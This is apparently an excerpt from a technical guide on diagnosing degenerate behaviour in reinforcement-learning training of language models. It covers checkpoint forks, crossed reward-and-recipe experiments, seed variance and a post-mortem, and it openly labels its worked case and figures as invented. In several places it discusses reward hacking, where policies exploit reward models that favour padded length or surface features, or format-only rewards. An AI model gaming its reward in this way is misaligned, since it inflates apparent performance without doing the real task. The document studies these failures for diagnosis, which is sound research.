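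Forking a run from a late checkpoint can hide the effect of a repair because the policy has already learned the degenerate behaviour. By step 105, the policies had lost most of their entropy, so GRPO had few differences in score to learn from. Forking from a checkpoint before the degeneration begins reduces this problem.

Comparing rewards from too early a checkpoint can be misleading. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for a simulated robot by copying the policy, value function and optimiser state at shared checkpoints and training the copies separately. Early copies gave unstable rankings or favoured a reward that later copies did not, and the result also depended on how long the copies were trained. A weak policy may not yet reach the situations in which two rewards differ.

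The saved optimiser state can also confound the comparison. With common Adam settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the old run's weight halves in about seven steps in the average gradient, but takes about 690 steps to halve in the average squared gradient. After a 40-step fork, the old run still has 96% of its original weight in the squared average. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) suggests that leftover momentum and weight decay can keep damaging a policy after the reward signal has disappeared. Resetting the optimiser removes the old averages but is itself a change, so both branches need the same treatment. With PPO, a value function trained on the old reward can also give misleading advantages after the reward is swapped.

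The comparison should be with the unchanged fork, not with a separate, shorter run that was trained to completion. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken during a long pretraining run did worse than models that completed their full training schedule on the same amount of data. The same problem could arise in reward training if the learning rate changes over the run.

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) forks training from 23 good checkpoints of a PPO agent to compare two recipes, standard PPO and a modified version. In each run, it randomly reverses the signs of some advantages to cause a collapse, then lets training continue normally. Both recipes start from the same checkpoints, so differences in their recovery come from the learning algorithm, apart from chance.

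Whether a run collapses can depend heavily on chance. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that five of eight runs of a learned simulator collapsed even though all eight used identical code. One configuration collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. If unchanged forks also fail five times in eight, a useless repair will appear to work in three of eight attempts on average, but it will appear to work three times in a row only about 5% of the time.

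Restarting training from an earlier checkpoint without changing anything is useful even if the model collapses again. Dong and colleagues found that neither returning to earlier checkpoints nor altering the training batches prevented collapse. This makes an unlucky batch an unlikely explanation, but the damage may have begun before the symptoms were visible. Trying the same repair from several checkpoints can show when it stops working.

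### Public checkpoints

Most of these tests require access to the original run, but a few open projects release checkpoints from reinforcement learning. The most useful series comes from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists six intermediate checkpoints for Ai2's OLMo2-7B-Instruct, one every 60 steps from step 60 to step 360, and the final model.

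Ai2's later Olmo 3 family includes RL-Zero models made for studying this kind of training. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* says they come with training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math* lists the logs as "coming soon". Users can load a checkpoint by its step number, as Tuwhy explains in *Olmo 3 7B Instruct OPSA*. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also plots reward, KL divergence and response length during the training of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

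Outsiders can use released weights to track length, repetition and style on new samples. They also need the original run's rollouts and reward scores to do a paired audit of it, and its optimiser state to fork it faithfully. Comparing different releases can mislead. For example, RL-Zero 3.1 calculates the loss differently from 3.0 and raises the length limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Kou and colleagues did not train Olmo 3, but the weights from its earlier training stages were enough for them to find that "wait" was almost absent after the first stage of pretraining, at 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens, and reached 4.03 after the next. Reinforcement learning therefore multiplied a habit the model already had. When they trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, the word did not multiply. The starting model alone therefore can't explain the increase, but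 the comparison does not show which difference between the two runs caused it.

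## How should an investigation proceed from symptom to verdict?

An investigation should start with the checks that take the least work, because their results can make the more demanding checks unnecessary or show which of them to run. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 128 problems per step and eight answers to each. The reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.5 points from a reward model that scores the explanation. The trainer divides each answer's loss by its length. Average length grows from 600 tokens to 900 by step 400 and to 2,000 by step 1,000. Accuracy rises from 50% to 62% by step 400 and stays there. Before going further, the team decides to call a run degenerate if its final answers average more than 1,200 tokens and are no more accurate than those of shorter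 runs.

### Checks that need no training

The team first measures length again at every saved checkpoint, using the same 500 problems each time, and gets the same curve, so a shift in the training problems doesn't explain the growth. Correct answers have grown from 500 to 1,700 tokens and wrong ones from 700 to about 2,490, so a change in the proportion of wrong answers doesn't explain it either. Only 1% of answers reach the token limit, which stayed the same throughout training. If many answers had been cut off, the team would have read the raw text to look for loops.

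The evaluation code also needs checking. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a reward for format alone, and validation accuracy appeared close to 100% throughout. The validation code had reused the training reward, so it reported format compliance as accuracy, and the result looked like reward hacking.

When prompted with the training template, the team's starting model answers in the right format and stops. If it had already rambled, they would have fixed the template and repeated the run before suspecting anything else.

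Verma recommends a similar order, checking data, reward, evaluation, framework, infrastructure and configuration before tuning hyperparameters. Verma also says that almost none of the problems people blame on the algorithm are caused by it. But Verma counts a wrong clipping range as configuration, whereas here it belongs to the recipe, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

Next, the team samples 16 answers to each fixed problem from the starting model, which takes about as much sampling as eight training steps. Reweighting these answers by reward forecasts an average length of 760 tokens, and best-of-16 selection gives 790. A forecast near 2,000 would have pointed mainly towards the reward, and one near 600 towards the recipe. The result suggests the reward favours somewhat longer answers. But the starting model rarely writes more than 1,500 tokens, so the forecast is unreliable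 for very long answers.

Saved rollouts from around step 500 include more long answers. Among answers to the same problem, the longer half scores 0.02 lower on correctness and 0.05 higher on explanation, a net advantage of 0.03. Padding an answer without changing its content also raises the explanation score, so the reward model favours length itself. If long and short answers had scored the same, the team would have investigated the recipe next. If long answers had scored higher only on correctness, the extra text might have been useful, and the team would have had to reconsider whether the model was degenerating.

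The last check in this group compares the original reward and loss rule with replacements on a frozen batch at step 500. The replacement reward leaves out the explanation score, and the replacement loss rule divides by a constant. The table shows the pressure on average answer length, with positive numbers meaning pressure towards longer answers.

| | Divide by answer length | Divide by a constant |
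|---|---|---|
| **Correctness and explanation** | +0.31 | +0.05 |
| **Correctness only** | +0.19 | −0.02 |

Changing the loss rule removes most of the pressure, and changing the reward removes some of it, so the team tests both in training. If all four numbers had been about the same, the team would next have checked other parts of the recipe and the sampling software.

### Forks and crossed runs

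The team restarts training from step 400, just before the growth speeds up. It runs three versions for 150 steps, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,350 steps. Much shorter runs could miss an effect, since Verma found that training curves lagged behind real changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

The unchanged forks end at 1,180 tokens, the forks with the new reward at 1,070, and the forks with the new loss rule at 980. Repeated forks vary with a standard deviation of 40 tokens, so the difference between two versions has a standard error of 33 tokens. Both changes therefore slow the growth. A team that only wanted a working model could apply both and stop here. If neither change had helped alone, the next fork should have combined them.

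To find out what each fault does over a whole run, the team trains all four combinations from the start, three times each. This takes 12,000 steps, about nine times as many as the forks took. The table shows final average lengths in tokens.

| | Divide by answer length | Divide by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness and explanation** | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Correctness only** | 1,450 | 800 |

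Accuracy ends between 61% and 63% in all four combinations. With the original loss rule, answers pass the 1,200-token threshold even when the reward checks only correctness, so the loss rule is enough to cause degeneration by the team's definition. The original reward does not cause degeneration when the loss rule is repaired, but it adds 550 tokens to answers under the original rule. With both repaired, answers still grow from 600 to 800 tokens. Most of that growth comes while accuracy is rising, so the extra tokens may be useful reasoning.

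### Four possible verdicts

A fault in the reward or the recipe is *sufficient* if it still produces the degeneration after the other has been repaired. The original run is degenerate in every row of this table. "Long" and "short" mean above and below the chosen threshold.

| Verdict | Original reward, repaired recipe | Repaired reward, original recipe | Both repaired | What the cheaper checks should show |
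|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward sufficient** | Long | Short | Short | The reward scores long answers higher, and selection without training also lengthens them |
| **Recipe sufficient** | Short | Long | Short | On a frozen batch, the push towards length remains when the reward changes and disappears when the recipe changes |
| **Both needed** | Short | Short | Short | The reward has a slight preference for length, which the original recipe magnifies |
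| **Neither** | Long | Long | Long | The symptom is present at step zero, or it depends on the template, prompts, token limit or software |

If only the fully repaired run produces short outputs, either fault alone is enough to cause the degeneration. A verdict of "neither" is reliable only if the repairs worked. For example, a replacement reward model trained on the same preference data could have the same bias, and the investigator would then wrongly rule out the reward as a cause.

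Hou's experiments include simple examples of a reward failure, a recipe failure and a failure outside both, all affecting accuracy rather than length. The format-only reward raised format compliance to 97% but left accuracy at about 24%, compared with 44% for a reward that checked correctness. In runs with 32 updates per batch, removing the clipping lowered accuracy by about 5 to 6 points. With no worked examples in the prompt, the starting model solved only 0.08% of problems, so hardly any group contained a correct answer to learn from, whatever the reward or recipe.

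A verdict applies only to the starting model and prompts in the experiment. *Tricks or Traps?*, for example, found that giving every token equal weight helped base models but did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

### How much could be chance?

Suppose that final length in the crossed runs varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma=120$ tokens. With $n$ runs per combination, the standard errors are

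$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac2n},\qquad\text{SE}_{\text{interaction}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac4n}$$

With three runs per combination, the error is 98 tokens for a difference between two averages and 139 tokens for the interaction. The interaction has the larger error because it combines four averages.

The original loss rule adds 650 tokens under the repaired reward, far more than chance would explain. The original reward adds 200 tokens under the repaired loss rule, but this effect could be zero, because its 95% interval runs from −26 to 426 tokens. With so few runs, the interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way. The interaction is 350 tokens, with an interval from about 30 to 670. The two faults probably reinforce each other, but the team can't tell how strongly.

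Real training can be noisier than this. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models with GRPO three times. The 7-billion-parameter model's final answers averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, and the 3-billion-parameter model's averaged 2,095 tokens, with a standard deviation of 245. Accuracy varied by only 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively, so runs with similar accuracy can still differ in answer length.

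Both standard deviations are about 12% of the mean. If the spread grows in proportion to length, comparing ratios makes more sense than comparing differences in tokens. In the constructed case, the original reward multiplies length by 1.38 under the original loss rule and by 1.25 under the repaired one. These factors differ by about 10%, with a standard error of about 14%, so the evidence for an interaction disappears on this scale. The loss rule still has a clear effect, multiplying length by 1.81 under the repaired reward.

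A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. If final lengths follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. Pooling the spread within all four combinations narrows this range to 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate.

Estimates of the noise in accuracy differ widely:

- *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three GRPO runs whose averages over six benchmarks were between 49.5% and 50.2%.
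- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent differed by about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another.
- *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 5 to 12 points over three GRPO runs, depending on the task.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards. On one behavioural measure, runs with the same reward differed more than the two rewards did, and the effect of one reward changed sign between seeds.

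Results can vary greatly between random seeds when the model rarely succeeds. Hou trained the 1-billion-parameter model on bare questions, of which it initially solved 0.23%. After 80 steps, accuracy was 8.9% with one seed and 1.3% with the other, apparently because early training depended on which few answers happened to be right.

Using the same seeds for both versions can remove some of the noise. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points between seeds, but the new method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points at every seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) measured the percentage of competition problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its method beat GRPO by 2.3 to 4.4 points at each of three seeds. But GRPO's best run, at 47.8%, beat the new method's two weaker runs, at 46.7%, so comparing single runs with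 different seeds could have reversed the result.

Verma gives a formula for planning the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per version, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes 99. In the constructed case, detecting a difference of 150 tokens would take about 10 runs per version, and detecting an interaction of that size would take about 20 per combination.

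The standard deviation in the formula must come from repeated training. The shaded bands in the plots of *Tricks or Traps?* show how much a smoothed curve moves from step to step, not how much repeated runs differ. Uncertainty from the evaluation alone is too small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the initial values of the trainable weights and the order of the data, and found that training variance was about twice the sampling variance. Testing one checkpoint twice, as *OpenThoughts-Agent* did, helps to separate evaluation noise from training noise.

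### What should the runs have in common?

Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps shows what each version achieves with a given amount of training, but it can make slow learning look like a repair. Suppose the original run ends with 2,000-token answers and 62% accuracy, and a supposedly repaired run ends with 900-token answers and 58% accuracy. If the original run's answers were also about 900 tokens long when it first reached 58%, the repair may only have slowed training.

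The result can also depend on which step the team chooses. In Hou's test of learning rates, the highest rate led the lowest at step 30, with 47.8% accuracy. By step 80, its accuracy had fallen to 37.2%, while the lowest rate's had reached 45.4%.

Comparing runs at the same score avoids mistaking slow learning for a repair. The score should come from a held-out test, because changing the reward also changes what the training score means. A noisy score can reach the target early by luck, so averaging over a few neighbouring checkpoints is better than using the first one that reaches it. If one run never reaches the target, this comparison is impossible, and the investigator should report the failure.

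Comparing two versions at equal KL divergence from the starting model shows whether they push the policy in different directions. This works less well when the symptom is length, because the divergence for a whole answer adds up over its tokens. A run with longer answers therefore tends to reach a given total sooner and is compared at an earlier stage of training. Dividing by length can cause the opposite problem, because predictable filler lowers the average per token.

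For excess length, the most informative comparison is usually at equal held-out accuracy, with the result at equal steps reported beside it. In the constructed case, the four combinations match on both accuracy and steps. Verma advises choosing the measure and the training budget before launching the runs, because in one set of runs that Verma reports, one method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while another had the highest training reward over a budget of 100 steps, which the first never completed.

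### Why a cure does not identify the cause

As the gap between the two meanings of "cause" showed, a cure can offset a fault without removing it.

In the constructed case, the team could have kept the original loss rule and added a length penalty. If the penalty contributed −0.31 to the pressure on length, it would cancel the original +0.31, and answers would stop growing. Having changed only the reward, the team might blame it, although most of the original pressure came from the loss rule. The penalty could also stop cancelling the pressure later, since the effect of the loss rule depends on the lengths of correct and wrong answers.

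A stronger KL penalty can hide a faulty reward in the same way. Suppose a reward model gives padded answers an extra 0.1 points. At the optimum, this multiplies their odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is about 148 at $\beta=0.02$ and only 1.65 at $\beta=0.2$. If the KL term is in the loss, strengthening it is a change of recipe, and it would remove most of the padding even though the reward model would still give padded answers the extra 0.1 points.

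*QLPO* shows that even a length problem caused by the reward might respond to a change of recipe. Its method samples 16 answers to each problem and trains on eight, keeping the proportion of correct answers about the same. The eight are mostly short correct answers and long wrong ones, so the updates favour shorter answers even though the reward is unchanged. Average length fell from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens for the larger model and from 2,095 to 1,071 for the smaller, with no loss of accuracy. An investigator who inferred the cause from whichever fix worked would blame the recipe here, but would blame the reward if a length penalty had worked on the same runs.

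A crossed design should use replacements that remove the suspected fault, such as a reward without the explanation score. If a team has already applied another kind of fix, it can compute an update on a frozen batch with and without that fix. If the push towards length returns without the fix, the original fault is still there.

### A real post-mortem

Verma's attempts to train Qwen3-14B to repair software show how easily a series of fixes can obscure the cause of a failure. The first run used plain GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to around four tokens. The second run added a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, a rule that limits updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. This run avoided the collapse, but it doesn't show which addition was needed because both were introduced at once.

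The third run strengthened both measures and changed the learning rate. Entropy stayed stable, but the reward declined, and Verma concluded that the loss had a length bias because it gave every token equal weight. The fourth run averaged the loss within each answer first and produced the first stable reward signal. It also added graded rewards for partial progress, some of which were given for length and activity instead of successful repairs.

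These runs can't support Verma's general conclusion that loss averaging causes this kind of length growth, because the fourth run changed both the averaging and the reward. A stable reward signal also doesn't measure length, and adding new rewards changes what that signal means. Two more runs, one with only the new averaging and one with only the new rewards, would have completed a crossed design with the third and fourth. Verma describes the series as making one change per version, but acknowledges in a later chapter that the second run didn't cleanly test one variable.

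Verma blames repetition on a shaped reward, which gives points for surface features such as length or keywords, together with a weak KL penalty. The warning signs are a steady or rising reward and growing KL divergence while a separate judge's scores fall, usually between steps 50 and 150. This pattern fits a faulty reward, but it is harder to establish that the weak penalty was also a cause. Showing that both were needed requires one run with the shaped reward and a normal KL penalty, and another with a plain reward and the weak penalty.

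Verma recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty and a penalty for overlong answers. All three remedies could stop the loops even if the shaped reward were sufficient to cause them. Scoring the same response with and without its repeated passages would take less compute as a first test.
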